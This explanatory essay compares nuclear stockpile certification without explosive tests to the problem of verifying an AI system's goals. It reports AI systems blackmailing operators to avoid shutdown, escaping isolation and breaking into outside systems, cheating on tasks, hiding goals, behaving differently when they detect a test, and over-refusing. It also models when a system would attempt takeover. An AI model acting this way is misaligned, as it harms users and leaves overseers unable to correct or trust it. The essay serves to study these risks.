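The test ban treaty's monitoring network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball calls the available data inconclusive and says nobody has independently confirmed the US accusations. China and Russia deny them. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connected the experiment to the allegations against China.

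Participants also disagree about what an "equal basis" would mean. Kimball says all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the test ban to forbid any self-sustaining chain reaction. Franklin Miller says Russia and China never replied when the United States told them of this interpretation, and that they in effect rejected it. If he is right, they could conduct very small tests without breaking the rules as they see them. Either way, a Chinese test provides no evidence about whether US warheads work.

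### The assessments of 2026

The officials responsible for US warheads continued to say they saw no technical need for a test. In March 2026 Correll told a Senate committee that he supported the latest annual finding that the arsenal was safe and reliable, according to Navy Times. Two days earlier, DiNanno had told another committee that the administration was still working out how to carry out Trump's order, and he did not rule out underground explosions.

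On 13 May Wright told senators there was no need for explosive testing, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *Wright: 'not a need for explosive testing'* (Salem, 2026). TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted more of the hearing. Wright said the laboratory directors and Correll had again vouched for the stockpile, but that the president might have "other reasons" to test. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, agreed on the technical question and said the decision was also geopolitical and political.

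These statements count against the simplest form of Schneider's charge that certification is political. The president had called for tests, and his officials could have pleased him by finding a technical reason to hold one. But their independence on this point does not show that they are right about the warheads, and the laboratories had an interest in protecting the programme that a return to testing might have displaced.

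### From stewardship to production

While these officials defended the results of stewardship, NNSA was giving it a smaller role. In *Remarks at SW21*, a speech at a 2026 symposium on strategic weapons, Williams said that "the era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over". He called the programme a tremendous success and promised to keep maintaining the current stockpile. But he said NNSA would now be mainly a production organisation, judged chiefly by whether it completed warhead programmes on time and within budget. He wanted to cut the time to field a new weapon from ten years or more to five. He cited the B61-13 bomb as a model. NNSA had produced the first one almost a year early after managers told staff to accept more "programmatic risk", a term that usually refers to cost and schedule.

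A more detailed internal NNSA memo, dated 11 February 2026, called for reusable weapon designs and "risk-informed certification processes", so that future changes to the stockpile would take years instead of decades. It also called for NNSA to approve pits based on qualified processes, equipment and staff, instead of evaluating each pit independently. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the expansion of pit production, published extracts from a leaked copy.

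The extracts do not define "risk-informed". It could mean concentrating effort on the parts of a warhead with the smallest margins, as the laboratories already try to do with QMU, or it could mean accepting less evidence to move faster. Approving a process instead of each pit is reasonable if the process is stable and inspectors know which properties matter. It is harder to justify for a new production line that has made few pits, because a problem with the process could affect every pit.

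The laboratories are also relying more on simulation in other kinds of testing. The missile for the W87-1 warhead is delayed, and Budil reports that Livermore and Sandia have found a way to postpone full-scale flight tests for several years by using simulations, ground experiments and flights on other vehicles. These flight tests involve no nuclear explosion, so the laboratories can still run them later and correct any mistakes. Budil also writes that validated models allow confident predictions even for configurations that nobody has physically tested. Miller is more cautious about moving away from tested designs.

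Tighter schedules make the overconfidence Miller worries about more dangerous, because a reviewer who finds a fault late will be under pressure to call it acceptable. Faster work could also help by giving designers practice in the skills that Miller says have atrophied. But practice corrects their judgement only where they can compare predictions with results, which they still can't do for a complete nuclear explosion.

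By early December 2026 the United States had not announced an explosive test. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was seeking to exchange visits to nuclear sites with China. In November the nuclear powers were holding consultations while Trump spoke of denuclearisation, according to *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The next annual reports from the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command were due on 1 December.

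## Which parts of the method have a counterpart for AI goals

If the United States resumed testing, its laboratories could explode a warhead underground and learn from the result. AI developers cannot safely run a comparable test for one of their hardest questions: what a very capable system would do if it had a real chance to escape human control. A realistic test would have to give the system that chance, and if the system took it, the test could cause the disaster the developers wanted to prevent.

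### Two goals that fit the same record

Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, from which the system's behaviour emerges. Developers therefore have to infer what a system pursues. A goal hypothesis is a proposed description of what a system pursues that also predicts how it will behave in new situations.

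Suppose an AI system runs a company's data centre. Under hypothesis A, it tries to do what its operators want, which includes letting them switch it off. Under hypothesis B, it tries above all else to keep the computers running, and it obeys the operators only because they would otherwise catch and retrain it.

Suppose that, under hypothesis B, obeying is worth 90 points to the system, a successful takeover 100 points and a failed one nothing. Attempting a takeover that would succeed with probability s is then worth 100s points on average, so the system should attempt it only if s is greater than 0.9. Below that value, the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Weapon designers would call this threshold a cliff, and in any responsible test, s is far below it.

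If an expert initially gives hypothesis B a 10% chance of being true, the expert should still give it 10% after a thousand safe tests, because both hypotheses predict the same results. A test at room temperature also can't reveal a warhead fault that appears only in extreme cold, but engineers can cool the warhead to test for it.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers have to make an AI system safe before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that its good behaviour has to continue once it is. The supplement compares this to testing Bob, a candidate for national dictator, by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

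The nuclear laboratories deal with their own missing test by combining several kinds of evidence, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Nuclear method | Closest AI counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiments | Staged scenarios without real stakes | A measured distance from the threshold |
| Validated physics | Interpretability and scaling laws | Equations that predict goals |
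| Archive of nuclear tests | Models with a known hidden goal | Goals that arose by accident |
| Annual assessment | Safety cases and outside review | A settled procedure and full access for reviewers |

These pairings are an interpretation and do not come from the AI developers. When AI researchers compare their work with older fields, they often choose other examples. OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power, and *If Anyone Builds It* mentions space probes, which must also work in conditions engineers cannot fully reproduce.

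### Staged scenarios

A staged scenario uses the real AI system, just as a subcritical experiment uses real plutonium. But researchers put the system in an invented situation where it seems to have an opportunity to do harm.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use.

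Hypothesis A predicts that a system will not blackmail its operators, so blackmail is strong evidence against it, unless the model was only playing along with a story. Good behaviour is weaker evidence for hypothesis A, because a system that fits hypothesis B would also behave well if it doubted that it could succeed.

How much weaker depends on whether the scenarios are convincing. Suppose again that hypothesis B starts with a 10% chance, and that each scenario has a 50% chance of convincing such a system that it could get away with a takeover. If the system behaves well in three scenarios, the chance of hypothesis B falls to 1.4%, the same result as for three successful tests of a warhead with a possible shared fault. But this assumes that each scenario's chance of convincing the system is independent of the others. If there is instead a 50% chance that the system sees through all of them,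 perhaps because they share a flaw, the chance of hypothesis B never falls below 5.3%, however many scenarios the researchers add.

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by looking for harmless situations in which two goals conflict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives an example from its work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). During reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and a grader rewards the better ones. Apollo found that as this training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions, or over what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. Here a safe test could tell apart two hypotheses about a model's goal, "please the user" and "please the grader". The test does not show what a model that favours the grader would do if it could take control of the grader.

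Another approach is to trick a weaker system into believing that it has a decisive advantage, and train it to behave well anyway. *If Anyone Builds It* objects that such a system is weak enough to be fooled and has only been told about a fake weapon, whereas a more capable system might build an escape route itself and understand it in detail. The nuclear laboratories accept a similar compromise when they implode a realistic mock-up made of a substitute metal.

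But the laboratories have a much better theory for bridging the gap. Physicists know exactly where a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, and they should be able to use Zeus, the neutron instrument under construction in Nevada, to measure how close an experiment comes to that point. In the data-centre example, nobody outside the system would know that the threshold was 0.9, or the system's estimate of its chance of success. Without those two numbers, developers cannot calculate a margin, so they cannot apply QMU.

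### Interpretability as a substitute for physics

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. If it allowed researchers to read a system's goals directly, they would not have to wait for those goals to affect its behaviour.

Researchers can already identify some of the parts of an AI model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to break down the internal activity of a Claude model into millions of "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One feature became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers artificially strengthened that feature, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

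The intervention showed that the feature influenced the model's behaviour and did not merely accompany it. The experiment resembles a shock test on a small sample of metal, which isolates and measures one property. Weapon scientists can put that property into equations for the whole implosion, but interpretability researchers have no equations that combine millions of features into a prediction of what the model will do in a new situation.

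Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that researchers can sometimes find and activate features, but describe the deeper machinery as "effectively opaque to human observers". They write that nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. This opacity is part of their case for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a halt but also considers interpretability important. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

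Better instruments alone would not be enough. If Anyone Builds It concedes that researchers with a good theory of how a system thinks could work out what internal state it would enter if it really could take over, and try to induce that state in the laboratory. But the link between the induced state and the real one would depend on a theory that nobody had tested in the real conditions. By the time the system could take over, it might also have changed a great deal or built successors that work differently.

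The supplement's example is Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. Small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, gave advance warning. The weapons codes also had an anomaly, the energy balance problem, but designers could still use the codes because they stayed near tested designs and kept adjusting the codes to the test results. The objection is therefore strongest against a claim about a system far more capable than any researchers have studied.

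Developers do have one kind of law that makes numerical predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), measured a model's loss, L, which is lower the better the model predicts text. When neither the amount of data nor the length of training was the limiting factor, they found that

L = (c/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of adjustable parameters and c is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has about 16% less loss (10^−0.076 is 0.84).

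A developer can use a law like this to forecast a model's performance before training it, which is closer to what the weapons laboratories want from their codes than anything in interpretability. But Kaplan and colleagues fitted the exponent to earlier results rather than deriving it from a theory, so the law has some of the weaknesses of a calibrated knob. It also predicts the wrong quantity for this purpose, because two models can be equally good at predicting text and pursue different goals.

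### Models with a known hidden goal

AI developers have no archive of AI systems that took over, comparable to the archive of nuclear tests. But they can build models with a known hidden goal and test whether investigators can discover it.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a Claude model the goal of getting high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). First they trained it on invented documents that described flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it does not belong. Then they trained it to exploit many of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

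The model also began to exploit flaws it had read about but had never practised exploiting. This is good evidence that it had acquired something like a goal, because memorised habits would not have predicted the new behaviour. It is also a small example of a goal hypothesis correctly predicting behaviour outside the training cases.

Four teams who did not know the goal then had up to three days to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They used interpretability tools, searched the data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour in conversation. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

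This is in one way a better check than the nuclear archive provides, because the audit teams had to commit to their conclusions before they learned the answer, while weapon scientists already know the results of the old tests. Researchers can also copy a model exactly and run it thousands of times, whereas a nuclear test destroys the device.

But the experiment was small. Three successes in three audits are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails up to 63% of the time, and that figure assumes the audits were independent, although all the teams examined the same model. The successful teams also had an advantage they might lack in a real investigation, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws. If a goal emerged by accident, there might be no such documents.

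Later experiments used AI systems as the investigators, which makes it practical to repeat an audit many times. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an automated investigator identified the hidden goal of the same model in 13% of its attempts. The figure rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the tests to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

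This dependence is the main weakness in comparing the experiments to the nuclear archive. The old tests were real nuclear explosions, and they included failures nobody had planned. In the hidden-goal experiments, researchers chose the goal and how to implant it. A method that finds such goals may still miss one that arises unintentionally in ordinary training, just as weapon designers missed faults they had not thought to look for. The experiments are therefore most useful for showing which methods fail. If investigators cannot find a deliberately implanted goal with a method, developers should not rely on that method to rule out unknown goals.

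### Safety cases

In the annual assessment, named people judge each warhead on the evidence and are responsible for that judgement. AI developers have begun to do something similar with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

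The procedure resembles the review of warheads in several ways, though OpenAI does not present it as a copy. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press, someone other than the author of the safety case must look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause all the training runs that rely on that case.

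The dissent report serves the same purpose as the red team in the annual assessment. It may also share that team's main weakness, which is having no means of gathering new evidence. The veto gives its holders more power than a laboratory director, who can only advise the president, but they are executives of a company that earns money from new models. US law protects the laboratory directors from punishment for their views, and no equivalent protection is mentioned for OpenAI's reviewers.

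OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the evidence the company relies on changes as a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to release to outside users. The model must pass a safety review before each move, as a Japanese news report on the document explains (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust good goals alone to prevent harm.

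This claim is more about barriers than goals, much like Sandia's case for the electrical safety of warheads. The approach becomes harder to sustain at later stages, when the model works outside its isolated environment and OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's own goals.

### Outside review

Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's warheads. Similarly, in the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August.

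The results did not always favor the company that ran the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflicted. However, they were easier than o3 to talk out of their rules, and they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

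The two companies are skilled rivals, like the weapons laboratories, but each examined the other's models only through the interfaces that outside programmers use. Neither could inspect the other's weights or training data, so both were in much the same position as the audit team that failed. A dual validation team from a rival weapons laboratory, by contrast, must have access to all the test data.

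Such tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do its worst damage inside the company developing it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research points out that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

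In November OpenAI therefore agreed to let outsiders work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look separately at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. This review is closer to the National Research Council's evaluation of QMU, which examined the laboratories' method rather than individual warheads.

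NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed and thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. But Apollo Research secured the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work. Once it does, outsiders will be able to judge how much the assessors could see, which they cannot do for the classified reviews of US warheads.

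All of these reviews are voluntary, whereas Congress requires the annual assessment. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's November 2026 proposal to make outside review of AI compulsory too. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training an advanced model or using a new one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees.

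The other two proposals concern speed. One would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors without human involvement, and the other would moderate the pace of progress across the industry. Amodei wants a law because one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. He has a stake in the proposals because he runs Anthropic, which would have to compete under the rules, but they would bind Anthropic as well.

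The proposed power to block a model goes beyond the nuclear arrangement, in which the laboratories report and the president decides. The annual assessment covers warheads that change slowly, and its reviewers start from requirements the military has already defined. An AI reviewer would instead have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk for a new model, and would have much less time. Each cycle of the warhead assessment took about 14 months in the mid-2000s. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely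 more than a few months apart.

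## Where the comparison with AI goals fails

A long review gives nuclear experts time to find mistakes in their evidence. AI developers could also take more time, but time alone would not solve some problems with evidence about a model's goals. For example, a model may detect that it is being tested.

### Recognising a test

Plutonium behaves the same way in an experiment as in a weapon under the same conditions. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because it can often detect the test from clues such as an implausible company in the scenario or a question that reads like an exam. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

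*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, recounts that leading models did well above chance when Needham and colleagues asked them in 2025 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. This shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently as a result. Anthropic found some evidence that they do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress signs that it was aware of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

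Newer models may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice compared two Anthropic models on a task that invited cheating. Some runs began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
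| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Comparing the models only with the line included would show an 87% fall in cheating, but without the line it fell by 40%. Peralice called the findings tentative because the work took a couple of days and these figures come from a single task. Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of peralice's other traps, but it sometimes falsely described its own solution, and it still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had an exploitable flaw.

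Anthropic also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an audit, and a model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links that awareness to a concrete choice. The blogger cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

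Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often the model mentions it, which can be misleading. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so counting only those would have suggested that awareness had fallen, even though the newer model was better at recognising tests.

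Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether interpretability tools could detect when a model thinks it is being tested but does not say so. They trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They applied three families of tools to the model's internal activity before the sign appeared, and none could reliably predict whether it would appear.

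This was meant to be an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous clues, but they were mostly clues found in exam questions. Without special instructions, the model marked about 91% of questions from a standard knowledge test as tests. It marked none of the *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios, the kind of staged situation in which other models had blackmailed people. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the tools than about how often models recognize the tests that matter most here.

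Researchers also disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models remark that they are in a test. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because it remarked on the test so often.

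The same uncertainty arose after a real incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts a cybersecurity exercise, reported by AISI in August 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

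Developers can treat a model's recognition of tests as one more uncertainty to measure. They can vary what they tell the model about a test, as peralice did, and use the change in its responses to estimate how much their other tests overstate its good behavior. They can also train the model to act consistently. In its constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

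Recognising a test may also make a model look worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may be more reckless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A faulty setup had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems.

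These corrections work best for a model that does not try to hide its goals. If a model recognized every version of a test as a test and behaved well in all of them, the measured difference would be zero, the same as for a model that behaves well everywhere.

### Before and after

Before 1992, US designers had set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions, including many from warheads of the same general kind as today's. But nobody has yet observed an AI system that could overpower the people overseeing it, and even a perfectly convincing test would use a system that could not really take over.

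In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the fundamental difficulty is that researchers do not get a second attempt if the methods that kept weaker systems safe fail once a system can kill people or resist correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply this reasoning to proposed safeguards, such as having several superintelligent systems police one another. Developers could try the arrangement with weaker systems, but it would still have to work the first time with superintelligent ones.

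The failed ignition forecast at Livermore supports part of this argument, and the fusion scientists at least had another ten years to correct it.

The main reply to the argument about before and after is that AI capability grows gradually. Developers will probably give AI systems small jobs first, then longer and more important ones, so each step will resemble the one before. A difference between two situations matters only if it changes how the system behaves, and the argument does not show that it will. A system with a dangerous goal would also have to hide it perfectly for years while still making mistakes at other tasks. It seems more likely that developers would see failures of increasing size along the way.

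*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, already lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, but it did not hide its misbehaviour completely.

Whether a takeover attempt would also come with a warning depends on what the system has to lose. In the data-centre example, obeying was worth 90 points and a successful takeover 100, so the system would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 90%. If it expected a model with different goals to replace it next month, obeying might be worth only 20 points, and it would attempt a takeover at any chance above 20%. The table shows what five increasingly capable models would do.

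| Chance that a takeover succeeds | If obeying is worth 90 points | If obeying is worth 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Obeys | Obeys |
| 10% | Obeys | Obeys |
| 30% | Obeys | Attempts takeover |
| 60% | Obeys | Attempts takeover |
| 95% | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover |

If obeying is worth 20 points, the third model attempts a takeover with a 70% chance of failing, and a failure would give the developers a clear warning. If obeying is worth 90 points, with capability growing at the same rate, four generations in a row behave perfectly and the fifth takes over. Gradual growth therefore helps only if some systems act early, because they have little to lose or overestimate their chances.

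The usefulness of a warning also depends on how developers respond to it. Suppose that 10% of newly trained models have a dangerous goal and that tests catch 80% of those. If developers discard every model that fails, about 2.2% of the models they release are dangerous. Suppose instead that they retrain each failed model until it passes, and that retraining removes the goal from half of the dangerous ones and teaches the other half to hide it. Then 6% of the released models are dangerous, and the tests can no longer detect any of them.

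The gradual approach is still much better than a single leap, because it gives researchers many chances to discover that a theory is wrong. But anyone who relies on it has to explain why the last step, when a takeover becomes worth attempting, is like the earlier ones in the system's incentives as well as its abilities.

### Models that change within weeks

Checking each AI model against the previous one also takes time, and new models are appearing quickly. Google's safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), dates from October 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, lists three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. The nuclear stockpile, by contrast, still consists of designs from the testing era, which the laboratories have studied for decades.

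One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, and the results vary widely. Faisal explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

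| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One model's cheating rate would have been a poor predictor of the rate for a closely related model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which came out six days later. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated three to eight times as often as the Gemini 4 models, whose rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Chance explains some of these differences, because there were only 25 scenarios. The true rate for Opus 5.5, for example, could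 be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These later models all cheated less, but the next change could be an increase. If the rate can change by a factor of eight between related models, a model that cheats 4% of the time could have a successor that cheats 32% of the time. In QMU terms, the uncertainty in applying one model's result to the next may be several times larger than the result itself.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to how capable it was, and that the researchers suspected its training methods instead. A developer therefore can't assume that two equally capable models will behave alike. It would have to compare how it trained them and know which differences matter. Weapon designers also lacked an agreed measure of how close a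 weapon was to a tested design, but they could use physics to help judge which differences mattered.

Developers nevertheless use evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that show up in many different situations. One of its four arguments for this claim is based on experience with previous Anthropic models. One limitation the report lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), in November Anthropic presented the alignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as a change from its previous assessment.

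A fault found in one AI model is probably stronger evidence about other models than a clean record is. In September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Mythos 5.1, up from its previous rating of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the change to recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was reasonable, because a fault in one model shows that the company's training and checks can let such a fault through. A clean record for an older model is weaker evidence, since any change in training could introduce a new fault.

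Rapid replacement also has an advantage, because it lets researchers check forecasts more often. The track record that Hopkins and Sharp wanted for warhead codes would take 29 tests, or about 29 years. If AI companies together released one model a week, researchers could publish a forecast of each model's cheating rate before testing it, and check 29 forecasts in under seven months. For behaviour that is common and safe to test, AI developers could build the kind of record that the nuclear laboratories never had.

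A developer can also choose not to replace a model. Stored warheads age, but a copy of a model's weights stays identical, so a developer could reserve the most sensitive work for an old model with a long record. It would still have to control the model's surroundings, because new tools, instructions or colleagues can change how the model behaves. The developer would also give up the abilities of newer models, while its competitors might not.

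### Showing that something is absent

Even a long record for an unchanged model might not be enough, because the developer has to show that the model has no dangerous goal. A warhead mainly has to work on demand, and occasional failures are tolerable. By JASON's rough estimate, about 2% of nuclear tests surprised their planners, yet the country continued to rely on its warheads. If one warhead fails, commanders may be able to use another, but a second AI system does not make up for the first one's escape.

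One-point safety is a closer parallel because it also concerns something that must not happen. Its limit, a probability of one in a million, was far too low for engineers to verify by counting accidents.

AI developers can count much further. Suppose that a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials. The highest failure rate p that this record leaves open at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

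A limit of 0.3% is far below the 45% limit from five successful warhead tests. But a popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day, and a 0.3% limit could still mean up to 3,000 failures per million tasks. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, which is impractical when testing for bomb accidents but feasible for software.

The formula assumes that the model treats each trial as real and that the testers notice every failure. If it recognises a share r of the trials and behaves well in those regardless, and the testers detect a share d of the failures in the rest, the limit for n clean trials becomes roughly

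p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r)d).

With 1,000 trials, a recognition rate (r) of 45% and a detection rate (d) of 50%, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 1.1%. Developers can make up for that by running more trials, as long as they know r and d. They can measure d by planting failures for the testers to find, but r is harder to measure, as the conflicting signals from Opus 4.6 showed.

Running more trials can't show how an AI agent will behave in a situation the trials leave out. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A thousand trials of a single agent without a failure would put an upper bound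 of 0.3% on its failure rate when it works alone, but no bound on its failure rate in a team.

Rare situations cause the same problem even when developers sample from real use. If a model always misbehaves in a situation that arises once in 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of including that situation. At ten million tasks a day, however, it arises about 100 times daily. A real opportunity to escape human control may be rarer still, and developers will try to prevent it, so even an enormous sample of ordinary tasks may not contain one.

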